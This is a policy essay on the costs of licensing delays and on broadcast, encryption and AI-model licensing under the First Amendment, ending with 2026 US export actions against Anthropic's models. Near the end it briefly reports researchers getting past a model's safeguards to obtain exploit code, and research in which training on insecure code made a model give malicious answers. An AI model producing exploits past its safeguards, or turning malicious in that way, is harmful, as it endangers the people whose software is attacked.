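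Waiting for approval could cost a company more than staff, paperwork and all its other licensing expenses combined, because a new model may lead its rivals for only a few months. An established company can keep selling its older models while it waits, but a newcomer may have nothing else to sell.

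## Economic estimates of what licensing delays cost

While a company waits for approval, its future customers go without the product. Economists have put a dollar value on this loss for telephone services that reached Americans late. Hausman (1997), in *Valuing the Effect of Regulation on New Services in Telecommunications*, estimated that the late arrival of mobile phones cost consumers close to $100 billion. The estimate's relevance to AI depends on his method and on what the FCC was doing during the delay.

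### The value of something nobody could buy

The method comes from the economist John Hicks, who described it in 1940. Before a service exists, nobody can get it at any price, which is much the same as its price being too high for everyone. The lowest price at which nobody would buy is called the virtual price. Once the service goes on sale for less, customers gain the difference between what they would have been willing to pay and what they do pay, which economists call consumer surplus. If demand falls in a straight line as the price rises:

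surplus = ½ × quantity × (virtual price − actual price)

Suppose a million people subscribe to a service at $10 a month, and the keenest would cancel if the price reached $20. Consumer surplus is half of a million times $10, or $5 million a month. If a rule raised the price to $12, 200,000 people would cancel and the surplus would fall to $3.2 million. If a rule kept the service off the market, consumers would lose the whole $5 million. This is why estimates of the cost of delay tend to be much larger than estimates of the cost of high prices.

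Nobody observes the virtual price, so Hausman inferred it from the price elasticity, the percentage change in purchases when the price rises by 1%.

### Voice mail

Hausman had data on voice mail in 18 states from 1991 to 1994, with prices from $2.80 to $11 a month. Comparing prices with sales could mislead, because a company may charge more where demand is strong. So he predicted each state's price from prices in other states, which reflect the national cost of the equipment but not local demand. This gave a price elasticity of demand of −1.61, compared with −0.82 without the correction.

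He then assumed that the elasticity was the same at every price. On that assumption some people would still buy at any price, so there is no finite virtual price, but the surplus is finite as long as the elasticity is greater than 1 in absolute value. Leaving aside the effect of income, it is:

surplus = spending / (elasticity in absolute value − 1)

With an elasticity of 1.61, the surplus is spending divided by 0.61, or $1.64 for every dollar customers spend. Hausman's full calculation, which allows for income, gives a surplus of $1.27 billion a year by 1994. He describes this as roughly what subscribers paid, which is less than the short formula gives.

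The formula is very sensitive when the elasticity is close to 1, and the elasticity estimate had a standard error of 0.52. Each dollar of spending would bring about $11 of surplus if the true elasticity were one standard error lower, at 1.09, but only 88 cents if it were one standard error higher. As a check, Hausman also tried a straight-line demand curve, which gave $480 million a year.

AT&T asked the FCC in 1981 to let it offer voice mail as part of its ordinary telephone service. The FCC refused, keeping to its Computer II rule that such services be offered through a separate company. The court decree that broke up AT&T then barred its former local companies from offering voice mail until 1988, and they started selling it in 1990. Hausman puts the delay at about ten years in his introduction but at five to seven years in his detailed account.

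The rules that let internet providers start without permission also delayed voice mail for households and small businesses by years, because they restrained the only companies ready to provide it. Licensing did not cause the delay. Any other company could have offered these customers voice mail without permission, and the FCC expected some to do so, but none did.

The FCC feared that AT&T would charge the costs of voice mail to its telephone customers. Hausman estimated the resulting economic loss at less than $100,000, against a gain of more than $1 billion. But the loss estimate leaves out money that would move from telephone customers to the company. Gregory Rosston, an FCC economist who commented on the article, thought those transfers could be large.

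### Mobile phones

For mobile phones, Hausman used a confidential survey of operators in the 30 largest metropolitan areas from 1989 to 1993. Average use cost $55 a month in Buffalo and $125 in New York. He estimated a price elasticity of −0.51. The short formula fails here because 0.51 minus 1 is negative. When the elasticity is below 1 in absolute value, customers as a group spend more as the price rises, so the calculated surplus is infinite.

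Hausman got around this in two ways. First, he counted only the gain since 1985, when the industry's figures begin, and got $49.8 billion a year, with a standard error of $22.6 billion. Second, he used a straight-line demand curve to get a lower bound. The surplus under such a curve equals spending divided by twice the elasticity, which gave about $24 billion on spending of $24 billion. He thought this too low and preferred a range of $31 billion to $50 billion.

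Estimates of consumer surplus can depend more on the assumed shape of the demand curve than on the data. Hazlett and Muñoz (2009), in *A welfare analysis of spectrum allocation policies*, estimated an elasticity of −1.12 from 28 countries. If elasticity is constant along the curve, that implies about $8 of surplus per dollar spent, but a straight-line curve implies 45 cents. They put the surplus from American mobile phones at $150 billion a year or more by then, and noted earlier research in which consumers gained at least ten times as much as operators. If AI is similar, a developer's lost profits would greatly understate what a delay costs the public.

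Hausman estimated the cost of the delay by asking what mobile phones would have been worth in 1983 if they had already been on sale for ten years. Assuming a price 50% above the 1994 price, he put the loss for 1983 at $33.5 billion in 1994 dollars. Assuming also that demand was half its 1994 level, he put it at $16.7 billion. He doesn't show how the yearly losses add up to $100 billion. Ten years at the lower figure would total $167 billion, so he presumably allowed for fewer customers in the early years.

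In an earlier study, written in 1991 for the consulting firm National Economic Research Associates, Jeffrey Rohlfs, Charles Jackson and Tracey Kelley reached a similar total. They put the loss at more than $86 billion, according to Kwerel and Williams in *Moving toward a Market for Spectrum*. The delay of 10 to 15 years that Ajit Pai cited at the Cato Institute also comes from this study. In a passage quoted in Reason's *We Could Have Had Cellphones Four Decades Earlier*, they reasoned that because the FCC set aside frequencies in 1970, it could have issued licenses by 1972 and companies could have opened for business in 1973. The first commercial system opened in Chicago in October 1983.

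The 1973 date is probably too early. AT&T got permission in March 1977 for a trial system in Chicago and didn't have it running until January 1979. No other country had a cellular network in 1973. Japan opened one in 1979, and the Nordic countries followed in 1981. The United States was about four years behind Japan. Other countries also had slow telephone monopolies, so the comparison doesn't rule out an earlier start, but a ten-year delay looks more like an upper limit than a central estimate.

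### Objections from Pakes and Rosston

Ariel Pakes, one of two economists who commented on Hausman's article when it came out, criticized its statistics. The model covered one product at a time and left out the answering machines or car phones that people might have used instead. The estimate of consumer surplus also depends on what people would do at prices nobody has ever charged, so the assumed shape of the demand curve largely determines the result.

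Pakes nevertheless believed the lower bounds because they fit common sense. He found it hard to imagine that the business customer who most valued a mobile phone would refuse to pay more than $100 a month for one. He accepted a loss of around $20 billion a year and thought the voice mail figure was, if anything, too low.

Rosston, then the FCC's deputy chief economist, questioned the assumptions about what would have happened without the delay. In 1974 and 1975 the FCC planned to allow one mobile operator in each area, but it allowed two by the time service began, so a quicker decision might have produced a monopoly. Rosston also doubted that phones would have cost only 50% more, since a handset cost $2,600 in 1983 and $250 in 1991. This is a serious problem for the larger estimates, because few people would have bought a mobile phone at 1975 prices.

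Rosston also suggested that the FCC might have withheld voice mail as a bargaining chip to make the telephone companies open their networks to competitors. Hausman replied that this treated consumers as pawns. Rosston was defending his employer, and Hausman had testified for the local telephone companies in a related FCC case.

### Causes of the mobile delay

Davis's chronology in *Cellular Mobile Telephone Services* shows that the FCC spent most of the 1970s deciding which frequencies mobile phones should use and who should have them, rather than checking whether the phones were safe.

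Television stations fought the reallocation of 1970, although they were not using most of their channels. Reason notes that the FCC had planned for 2,002 stations, but only 603 were on the air in 1962. Small mobile operators, whose older systems could handle few calls, expected the new technology to ruin them. Motorola, which sold radios to those operators, argued with AT&T for years over the technical design.

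The FCC revised its plan in 1974 and again in 1975. The small operators went to court and lost in 1976, but the judges warned that rival applications would lead to long hearings in nearly every large city. In 1980 the FCC started another proceeding, in which it settled on two operators per area. It then received 194 applications for the 30 largest markets and more than 90,000 for the smaller ones, where it awarded licenses by lottery.

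The FCC's demand for trial systems was the nearest thing to a test before approval. In July 1975, AT&T applied to run one. Motorola and the small operators objected, and the FCC took 20 months to grant permission. The trial served 2,000 customers and showed that the system worked, but it was not designed to find out whether mobile phones could hurt anyone.

Even if an agency had carefully estimated the cost of delay in 1975, it would probably have been badly wrong, because nobody then knew how large the mobile market would become. AT&T once predicted about a million mobile subscribers by 1999, but there were already 42 million by the end of 1996.

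### The FM move of 1945

For FM radio, officials did weigh a forecast harm against a delay. Edwin Armstrong patented FM in 1933, and it produced much less static than AM. Commercial FM stations had broadcast between 42 and 50 megahertz since January 1941. In June 1945 the FCC moved them to 88–106 megahertz, where the roughly 400,000 existing FM sets couldn't receive them without a converter.

The FCC explained why it was moving FM to new frequencies in a decision reprinted by the broadcasters' association (NAB, 1945). In years of high sunspot activity, signals on the old frequencies could travel thousands of miles and drown out local stations. The FCC expected this to happen for 470 hours per sunspot cycle if the next cycle resembled the last, and for up to 2,650 hours if it matched the worst on record. A cycle lasts about 11 years, so that is between 0.5% and 3% of the time, although most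 of it would fall within three years. The drawbacks of moving, according to estimates the FCC had heard, were a two-year delay for FM, later reduced to four months, and a cost of about $10 for a converter.

Armstrong disputed both of the reassuring figures. He said the next year that a converter would cost at least $50, according to Television Digest (1946), and later put the delay at more than two years. His figures may be too high, since he was the move's fiercest critic, but manufacturers who wanted a quick decision had reason to guess low.

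The Hoover Institution's review blames the FCC for delaying FM by decades. Slotten's *Rainbow in the Sky* (1996) confirms that FM's audience did not overtake AM's until after 1979, but questions the usual story of a conspiracy against it. The review says NBC asked for the FCC's 1945 decision to move FM to new frequencies, but Time's *Radio* reported that year that NBC's parent company, RCA, had opposed the move. In 1950 an FCC commissioner complained that FM channels "go begging". Broadcasters didn't want frequencies they could have had, so the 1945 decision can't account for the whole delay. It may have discouraged investors, but that is hard to measure.

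### Phones under flexible licenses

Older radio licenses specified both the service and the technology, so television stations couldn't switch to mobile telephone service. Kwerel and Williams, who worked at the FCC, estimated that letting one Los Angeles station switch would be worth more than $1 billion to society.

The FCC later gave mobile carriers much more freedom in using their frequencies, most of which they had bought at auction or from earlier holders. Apple began planning the iPhone in 2005 and made a deal with a carrier that already had a license, so it didn't have to ask officials for frequencies or persuade them that the public needed a smartphone. Hazlett told the Cato Institute forum that carriers competed so hard for the phone that Apple in effect paid less than nothing for access to the airwaves.

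Hazlett also said that Apple did not need Washington's permission to launch the iPhone, which is a slight overstatement. Like other devices that transmit, the iPhone needed FCC equipment certification, but this took months at most and covered only its radio signals. The comparison with the 1970s is uneven because Apple could use networks that others had spent two decades building. It still shows that a licensed industry can bring out new products quickly when the license doesn't tie its holder to one product.

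### The same arithmetic for AI

All these estimates count the benefits people lost while they waited, but none subtracts the harm that the delay may have prevented, such as crashes caused by drivers on the phone. That omission probably matters little for voice mail and mobile phones but a great deal for AI, where the purpose of the review is to prevent harm.

A simple calculation puts both sides together. If a product brings a steady benefit each year, a delay costs that benefit multiplied by the length of the delay in years. A review is worth the wait if it reduces expected harm by more than that. The table compares a review of 30 days, the longest period in the federal scheme of 2026, with longer delays. It assumes a benefit of $50 billion a year, as in Hausman's upper estimate for mobile phones, and a possible disaster that would cost $500 billion. (Neither number is an estimate for AI.)

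| Delay | Share of one year's benefit | Cost | Necessary cut in the chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 8% | $4.1 billion | 0.8 percentage points |
| 1 year | 100% | $50 billion | 10 percentage points |
| 10 years | 1,000% | $500 billion | 100 percentage points |

The ten-year delay costs about 122 times as much as the 30-day review. It would break even only if disaster were otherwise certain and the delay ruled it out completely. The 30-day review would almost break even, before counting the cost of the tests, if it lowered the chance of disaster from, say, 1% to 0.2%. That reduction, the same as in the earlier example of a developer deciding whether to pay for tests, would save an expected $4 billion. If the disaster would instead cost $5 trillion, the 30-day review would need to cut the chance by only 0.08 percentage points to break even, and the ten-year delay by 10.

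The benefit in the table is probably too high for a single AI model. Mobile phones had no close substitute, while a new model usually replaces one that is slightly worse, so its benefit is only the improvement over what people can already use. If that improvement is worth $5 billion a year, a 30-day wait costs about $410 million. The wait would be justified if it cut the chance of the $500 billion disaster by about 0.08 percentage points.

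However, the delay could be longer than planned. A 30-day review that took a year would cost 12 times as much, and the FCC's history gives some reason to worry about that. Pai said his FCC had set itself a one-year deadline for deciding whether a new technology was in the public interest, which was an improvement but would be a very long time in AI. Repeated reviews could also lengthen the delay. The public stays about 30 days behind if a developer keeps working on its next model during each review, but would be 120 days behind after four models if the developer had to stop and wait each time.

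Officials would also lack good data for this calculation. As Pakes pointed out, Hausman's method works only after a product has gone on sale, because it requires data on purchases and prices. The reduction in harm is even harder to estimate, and it depends on what happens after the tests. If reviewers can't require changes, finding a danger prevents harm only when the developer chooses to act on the warning.

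## Court cases on licenses and censorship

An agency that can refuse a license can also insist on changes, and in broadcasting those changes have often concerned what stations said on the air. Congress tried to prevent this with Section 29 of the Radio Act of 1927, which gave the commission no "power of censorship" and forbade any rule that would interfere with free speech by radio (reprinted in Kahn, *Documents of American Broadcasting*). The ban is still law. But stations had to renew their licenses regularly by showing that renewal would serve the public interest, and courts soon let the commission use old programs as evidence.

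### Brinkley and Shuler

John Brinkley became famous for implanting goat glands in men who hoped to regain their virility, according to the media history site Revolutions in Communication. He also controlled KFKB, a radio station in Milford, Kansas. For three half-hours a day on air, he diagnosed listeners he had never met from their letters and told them what to take. In *KFKB Broadcasting Ass'n v. Federal Radio Commission* (1931), the D.C. Circuit quoted his advice that a woman called Tillie take Women's Tonics 50, 67 and 61 for three months. On one typical day he prescribed for 44 people and recommended his own numbered remedies to 34 of them. Advertising for Brinkley's hospital and fees from druggists who sold the remedies made up 91% of the station's income in early 1930.

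The commission refused to renew the license, and the court upheld the refusal. The judges reasoned that because frequencies were limited, the commission had to consider "the character and quality of the service", and that a station's record was a good guide to its future. Brinkley argued that this was censorship. The judges replied that nobody had examined the programs before they aired, and that the commission was only taking note of "past conduct".

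Brinkley was an easy target because he prescribed for patients he had never seen, which is dangerous whether done by radio or by mail. An ordinary law against the practice would have dealt with it. But the court's argument from limited frequencies didn't depend on the danger, so the commission could use the same argument against a station that had hurt nobody.

Robert Shuler, a Methodist minister in Los Angeles, used the station KGEF to attack judges, the board of health, Jews and the Catholic Church. Courts had twice convicted Shuler of contempt for remarks about pending trials. He once announced that he would reveal damaging information about an unnamed man unless a $100 contribution arrived, and several people paid. An examiner heard 90 witnesses and recommended renewing the station's license, but the Federal Radio Commission refused, partly because it found the broadcasts sensational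 rather than instructive.

In *Trinity Methodist Church v. Federal Radio Commission* (1932), the D.C. Circuit upheld this decision too, calling it "neither censorship nor previous restraint". Shuler could keep saying the same things, subject to suits for slander, but he couldn't demand a frequency to broadcast them.

A previous restraint, now usually called a prior restraint, is a legal bar on speech before it is published, and American courts presume it unconstitutional. A year earlier, in *Near v. Minnesota*, the Supreme Court had applied this rule to a newspaper that Minnesota had shut down as a public nuisance because of articles it had already printed. The Court held that the shutdown was still a prior restraint because it stopped future issues. Refusing to renew KGEF's license had the same effect on Shuler's future broadcasts. The D.C. Circuit cited *Near* but treated a broadcaster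 as someone borrowing a public channel. In 1933 the Supreme Court declined to review the ruling, which it cited in later broadcasting cases.

### NBC and Red Lion

In 1941 the FCC announced that it would refuse a license to any station whose contract stopped it from carrying another network's programs. Mutual, a rival of NBC and CBS, had the rights to the 1939 World Series, and the FCC had found that NBC and CBS used such contracts to keep the games off stations in towns that had no other stations. NBC and CBS sued, arguing that the FCC was only a sort of traffic officer for the airwaves.

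The U.S. Supreme Court ruled against the radio networks in *NBC v. United States* (1943). Justice Frankfurter wrote that Congress had given the FCC "the burden of determining the composition" of radio traffic. He rejected the networks' free speech argument, reasoning that radio can't be open to everyone who wants to use it, so refusing a license on valid public-interest grounds doesn't deny free speech. But he also wrote that Congress had not let the FCC choose among applicants by their "political, economic or social views". Ronald Coase later replied to Frankfurter's defense of the FCC's power to choose among applicants.

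This limit is hard to enforce under so loose a standard. An official who dislikes a station's politics can call its programs sensational, as the commission had done with Shuler. Justice Frank Murphy objected in his dissent that the FCC was using its power over stations to control the networks, which Congress hadn't clearly put under its authority. An AI agency could similarly refuse a license to any developer that sold to customers or used suppliers the agency disapproved of.

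*Red Lion* (1969) concerned programs directly. The FCC's fairness doctrine required stations to cover public issues and present opposing views. In 1964 a station in Red Lion, Pennsylvania, aired an attack by the evangelist Billy James Hargis on Fred Cook, who had written a critical book about Barry Goldwater. Cook asked for free time to reply, the station refused, and the FCC ordered it to give him the time.

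The Supreme Court sided unanimously with the FCC. It imagined 100 people who want to broadcast but only 10 frequencies. All have an equal claim, but the government must turn 90 away or nobody will be heard. The ten who get licenses therefore have no constitutional right to keep everyone else off their frequencies, and the government can make them share. On this reasoning, listeners' rights come before the broadcaster's. Broadcasters argued that technology had ended the shortage, but the Court found that new uses for the spectrum had kept pace with better equipment.

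Coase's objection applies here too, since an auction would also leave only ten stations. The Court wanted the public to hear more views, which is a better reason for the fairness doctrine than the shortage of frequencies, but the doctrine serves that goal only if stations don't avoid controversy to escape complaints. The broadcasters warned that stations would do so. The Court thought this speculative and said it could reconsider if the warning proved true.

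There is some evidence that the fairness doctrine discouraged criticism of the government. According to a historian writing for the Cato Institute, the conservative broadcaster Dan Smoot accused President Johnson in 1964 of using the Gulf of Tonkin incident to win votes. The administration used the doctrine to make stations air its response for free, which the historian says discouraged later criticism. The FCC dropped the doctrine in 1987, after President Reagan vetoed a bill to preserve it, but the Supreme Court has never overruled *Red Lion*.

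### WXUR and Judge Bazelon

Carl McIntire, a fundamentalist minister, controlled WXUR, a radio station near Philadelphia. Church groups and civil rights organizations asked the FCC to take away its license, complaining that it attacked other religions and politicians. The FCC refused to renew the license in 1970. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal on 25 September 1972 in *Brandywine-Main Line Radio Inc v. Federal Communications Commission*.

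Judge David Bazelon, one of the best-known liberal judges of his time, accepted the decision at first but filed a dissent less than six weeks later. Reason's *FCC Threats Against Jimmy Kimmel Echo a Century of Speech Control* quotes him as writing that the FCC had "dealt a death blow" to the station's freedom of speech. He added that the public had lost access to information and ideas. The fairness doctrine was supposed to give listeners more views, but it had helped remove a station that offered unusual ones.

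WXUR lost its license partly under the fairness doctrine and went off the air in 1973. The FCC had also found that the owners misled it about their programming plans, and one of the two judges in the majority relied only on that finding. Reason's description of the case as the only time a station lost its license under the fairness doctrine is therefore slightly too strong.

### Pressure without a refusal

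The number of licenses the FCC refuses is a poor measure of its influence, since a station that fears losing its license may change its programs before the FCC acts. Dean Burch, who chaired the FCC under President Nixon, called this "regulation by raised eyebrow". Nixon's aide Charles Colson visited the three networks to remind them of their legal position, and reported that "ABC will do anything we want".

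In September 2025 ABC's late-night host Jimmy Kimmel joked about how Trump supporters were describing the man accused of killing the activist Charlie Kirk. The FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, said the matter could be settled "the easy way or the hard way". ABC suspended the show but, after a public outcry, reversed its decision within a week. In March 2026 Carr threatened stations' licenses over their reporting on the Iran war.

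Carr cited the statute as his justification. He argued that broadcasters must serve the public interest because they hold public licenses, and that the war coverage was "news distortion", which an FCC policy from the late 1960s prohibits. The courts upheld the public-interest duty in *NBC* and *Red Lion*, but the distortion claim is much weaker. The FCC has traditionally required evidence that a station deliberately falsified the news, and neither a joke nor unfavorable war coverage is evidence of that. *NBC* also rules out choosing license holders by their politics.

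Reason and the Cato Institute are longstanding critics of broadcast licensing, but Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, also objected to Carr's remarks, comparing them to a mafia threat. It is impossible to say how much the remarks influenced ABC, which also had to consider its viewers and affiliated stations. The Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that officials may not use regulatory threats to make companies punish someone else's speech. However, a company may prefer not to sue an agency whose approval it needs for its next merger.

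### Newspapers and the internet

Five years after *Red Lion*, the Court considered almost the same duty for a newspaper. Pat Tornillo, a teachers' union leader running for the Florida legislature, demanded that the *Miami Herald* print his replies to its editorials criticizing him, a right that Florida law gave candidates. In *Miami Herald v. Tornillo* (1974), without mentioning *Red Lion*, the Court unanimously struck down the law because it would make editors print what they had chosen to leave out.

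Tornillo's lawyers pointed out that most cities were down to one newspaper and that starting another cost too much. The Court took this seriously but didn't think it justified the law. High costs also keep the number of frontier AI developers small, so under *Tornillo* their small number wouldn't justify supervising their models' output, if models count as speech.

In *Reno v. ACLU* (1997), the Supreme Court treated the internet like newspapers rather than broadcasting and struck down the ban on sending indecent material to minors online. The Court reasoned that the broadcasting cases didn't apply because the internet had no history of close federal supervision, users rarely came across indecent material by accident, and the internet was hardly a scarce resource, since anyone with a telephone line could reach a large audience.

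*Red Lion* would give an AI agency little support because the scarcity rationale applies poorly to AI, as shown earlier. If models are speech, courts will probably treat a license for them more like a license for newspapers than one for broadcasters. Otherwise, the Constitution limits licensing much less. The closest cases on whether models are speech concern encryption software.

### Bernstein and the encryption licenses

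In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition, and exporting it required a license. Putting it on the internet counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, had written an encryption program called Snuffle. The State Department refused permission to publish the program or an academic paper describing it, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024).

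Bernstein sued and won. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit held that source code, the form in which people write and read programs, can be protected speech, because cryptographers use it to explain ideas much as mathematicians use equations. It was still protected even though it could also run on a computer. The judges also found that the license was a prior restraint without proper safeguards. Officials could refuse a license whenever they thought an export might harm national security, they had no firm deadline, and applicants couldn't appeal to a court. Oddly, the rules allowed people to export the same code if it was printed in a book.

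The ruling has no legal force, because the full court withdrew it to rehear the case and the government settled before the rehearing. It also did not cover object code, the ones and zeros that a machine runs. Two other appeals courts agreed that source code is speech, but the government's side still won in one of those cases, *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001). The court kept in place an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program did.

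### Whether weights are speech

Rozenshtein argues that model weights are much more like object code than source code. People write source code partly for each other, but nobody writes weights or can read an idea off several billion numbers. Weights are mainly used to make a machine do something. He borrows an analogy from the law professor Orin Kerr, who says a padlock isn't speech even though letting someone take it apart is the best way to explain how it works.

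The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group that represented Bernstein, disagrees. In a comment on the 2026 controls on Anthropic's models, EFF says that "code is speech" and that limits on access to AI models raise the same concerns as the old limits on encryption. It argues that people need these tools to express themselves and share knowledge. EFF accepts that real cybersecurity risks may justify limited rules if the rules are rational and evenhanded.

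EFF's slogan is too broad as a summary of the cases. The Ninth Circuit protected code that people read, and *Corley* shows that calling code speech doesn't settle whether the government can restrict it. EFF's argument about users is stronger. Rozenshtein concedes that a ban on distributing weights could violate people's rights if it kept them from using a model, just as a ban on selling a video game would. He thought this was a minor problem in 2024 because most people used models over the internet, but it matters more now that open-weight models are becoming popular.

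*Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment* (Paradis, 2024) makes a better case for protecting the weights themselves. A music file, like a set of weights, is unreadable until a machine decodes it, but the song is still protected. Developers also choose the text they train on, and a model trained only on Fox News transcripts will differ from one trained only on MSNBC's. The Supreme Court said in 2024 that compiling other people's speech can be expressive even when algorithms do the compiling. Paradis concludes that weights are a compilation of this kind, and that laws aimed at the size or distribution of language models must meet the strictest First Amendment test.

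The comparison with music is a good answer to the point about readability. The argument about compilation is less convincing because it requires a law that restricts the choice of text. A compute threshold applies whatever the developer trains on, and the thresholds in California and New York don't single out language models. However, in 1983 the Court struck down a Minnesota tax on paper and ink that applied regardless of what newspapers printed, because the tax fell only on the press, and mostly on a few large papers. A license only for large language models would be open to a similar objection.

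Whether the First Amendment protects a model's outputs is a separate question. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) argues that outputs are speech and that letting the government decide what a model may say would be worse than protecting them. The law professor Peter Salib thinks that outputs aren't the speech of any protected speaker, but that the First Amendment still gives some protection to tools for speaking and to people who want to listen. Even on his view, a law against models that criticize the president would be unconstitutional.

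### Measured hazards and judgments about speech

Salib, Rozenshtein and Doni Bloomfield developed this position in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*, about a California safety bill that the governor later vetoed. They think a state may restrict a model's weights because of what the model can do, such as help someone make a biological weapon, but not because of what it expresses. China's system, as Paradis describes it, does regulate expression, requiring AI systems to adhere to "socialist core values". Officials review the training data and the answers, so developers filter out terms such as "Winnie the Pooh", a mocking nickname for Xi Jinping.

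Some tests clearly measure hazard. For example, an official can give a model a practice network and count how many machines it breaks into, without considering how it writes. A test of political balance clearly concerns speech, because someone has to decide which answers are fair. So does a review of the document in which a developer sets out a model's values. Frazier (2026), in *Who Writes the AI Constitution?*, warns that regulating the contents of such a document would raise First Amendment problems.

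Tests for biological weapons are harder to classify because graders have to read what the model writes. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, warn that a court might therefore call such a test content-based, meaning that it treats speech differently according to its topic or message. Courts apply strict scrutiny to content-based rules, requiring them to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest, and apply a less demanding standard to content-neutral rules.

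A rule can be content-neutral even if officials must read the text to apply it, as the Supreme Court held in a 2022 case about billboards. But a rule against weapons instructions singles out a topic, so an agency should expect strict scrutiny. The agency could still win. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Court upheld a ban on training designated terrorist groups in peaceful dispute resolution, and didn't require proof that an attack was imminent. Instructions for a weapon are far more dangerous than that training. The precedent is imperfect, though, because the case concerned help given directly to named groups, whereas a developer offers a model to the public.

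A license may be easier to defend in court when the harm it targets doesn't depend on changing someone's mind. Mark and Scher cite a ruling from 2000 about software that told customers when to buy and sell currency futures. The court let the government require the seller to register because customers were meant to follow the signals mechanically. Code that breaks into a computer also works whether or not it convinces anyone. But a model that is unusually good at political persuasion acts only by changing people's minds, and the First Amendment protects persuasion even when it succeeds. OpenAI's safety framework once tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk, but the government probably couldn't use that risk to justify a license.

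By this measure, the distinction holds for hacking tests and fairly well for weapons tests. It is less secure when a model fails, because the developer then has to retrain it, which can change its answers on other subjects. Mark and Scher cite research in which training a model to write insecure code made it give malicious answers in unrelated conversations, and findings that safety training can increase political bias. Courts usually tolerate such side effects if the government didn't intend them and the rule is no broader than necessary.

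Pretext is a bigger risk, because an agency that dislikes a model's politics could order more tests or call the results inconclusive. Londono (2026), in *We're Setting Guardrails on AI, but What About the Government?*, objects that few clear rules limit how the government may punish AI companies. Officials have also shown an interest in what models say. A 2025 executive order required federal agencies to buy only politically neutral language models. A government has more freedom as a customer than as a regulator, but the same officials might find it hard to ignore a model's politics when issuing licenses.

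### Safeguards for a license

Mark and Scher list four safeguards that courts have required when a license affects speech.

- Officials need clear standards. In *Shuttlesworth v. Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court rejected an ordinance that let a city refuse a march for reasons of "public welfare", "morals or convenience".
- They must decide promptly. Dallas lost a case in 1990 because its license for adult businesses depended on inspections that had no deadline.
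- The applicant must be able to get a quick ruling from a court.
- The government must justify a refusal. This comes from *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), about a Baltimore exhibitor who showed a film without submitting it to the state's censors. Maryland admitted that it would have approved the film, but the exhibitor still won because the procedure was unfair.

Broadcast licensing would probably fail the first and last of these requirements if courts treated stations like newspapers. "Public interest, convenience, or necessity" is about as vague as Birmingham's ordinance, and the D.C. Circuit told Brinkley that the applicant bore the burden of proof.

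Some AI proposals have the same problem. Gary Marcus's plan would require a company to make a safety case before it got a license, which puts the burden on the developer. Mark and Scher also favor safety cases but don't explain how to reconcile them with *Freedman*. The Dallas case may offer a way. The leading opinion didn't make the city go to court to defend each refusal, because officials were checking businesses against set criteria and a business that was refused a license had good reason to sue. Published tests with a fixed pass mark would fit that exception better than a general judgment that a model is safe.

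In *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, Mark (2025) also says that a content-neutral license needs to meet none of the four requirements. This goes too far, because the Supreme Court has said that even a content-neutral permit for events in a park needs adequate standards and effective review by a court. The paper is a useful checklist, but Mark presents it only as a starting point for further work.

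Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, recommends building First Amendment protections into any license for weights, although it is unclear whether weights are speech. This seems sensible because the protections would place little burden on an honest agency, and without them a court could strike down the whole system years after developers and officials had come to depend on it. They would also have helped Shuler, in whose case the examiner recommended renewal and the commission had no fixed standard to apply.

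Court review would be the hardest safeguard to provide, because the evidence that a model can help build a weapon may be dangerous to publish. In 1979 a federal judge stopped *The Progressive* magazine from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works, and the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Judges can look at secret evidence in private, but a developer can't challenge a test result that its lawyers aren't allowed to see.

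## Observations of frontier AI licensing in 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give foreigners access to its two newest models. Anthropic took both offline for everyone within hours. Commerce's letter named no standard that the models had failed and applied "until further notice", so it lacked two of the safeguards that courts expect when a license affects speech.

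No act of Congress requires a license to release an AI model, but two leading developers spent part of the summer of 2026 waiting for officials to agree to their releases. Those waits are the first direct evidence of how an American license for frontier models might work.

### The order of 2 June

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and let only a few dozen trusted organizations use it. The White House then argued for weeks over how to respond. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of mandatory testing, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*, but the White House scrapped it in May.

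The order that President Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to set up a classified set of tests for hacking ability and a voluntary framework for developers. The director of the National Security Agency would use the tests to decide which models were "covered frontier models". Under the framework, a developer could ask whether its model was covered, help choose "trusted partners" to receive the model early, and give the government access for up to 30 days before those partners received it. The public could therefore wait longer than 30 days.

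The order states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". But it doesn't forbid licensing under other laws, and a later section preserves every power that agencies already have. The order also creates no rights enforceable in court, so a developer couldn't sue the government to enforce that provision.

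### The letter to Anthropic

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic put Fable, which has strong safeguards, on general sale and gave only vetted security partners access to Mythos, which has fewer. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, then found a way around Fable's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws. In one case it also wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw.

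Commerce responded with an "is informed" letter. Export law normally relies on published lists of goods and technologies that need a license. In an "is informed" letter, the department instead privately tells one company that a particular export now needs a license, and the requirement takes effect without public comment. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to S&P Global (2026), Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export control bureau, told a House committee that these letters don't need the sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments that license applications get.

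According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), the letter threatened criminal and civil penalties. The law firm HSF Kramer says Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply. The letter covered foreigners everywhere, including those employed by Anthropic. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable the models for all customers to be sure of complying. It later explained that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time.

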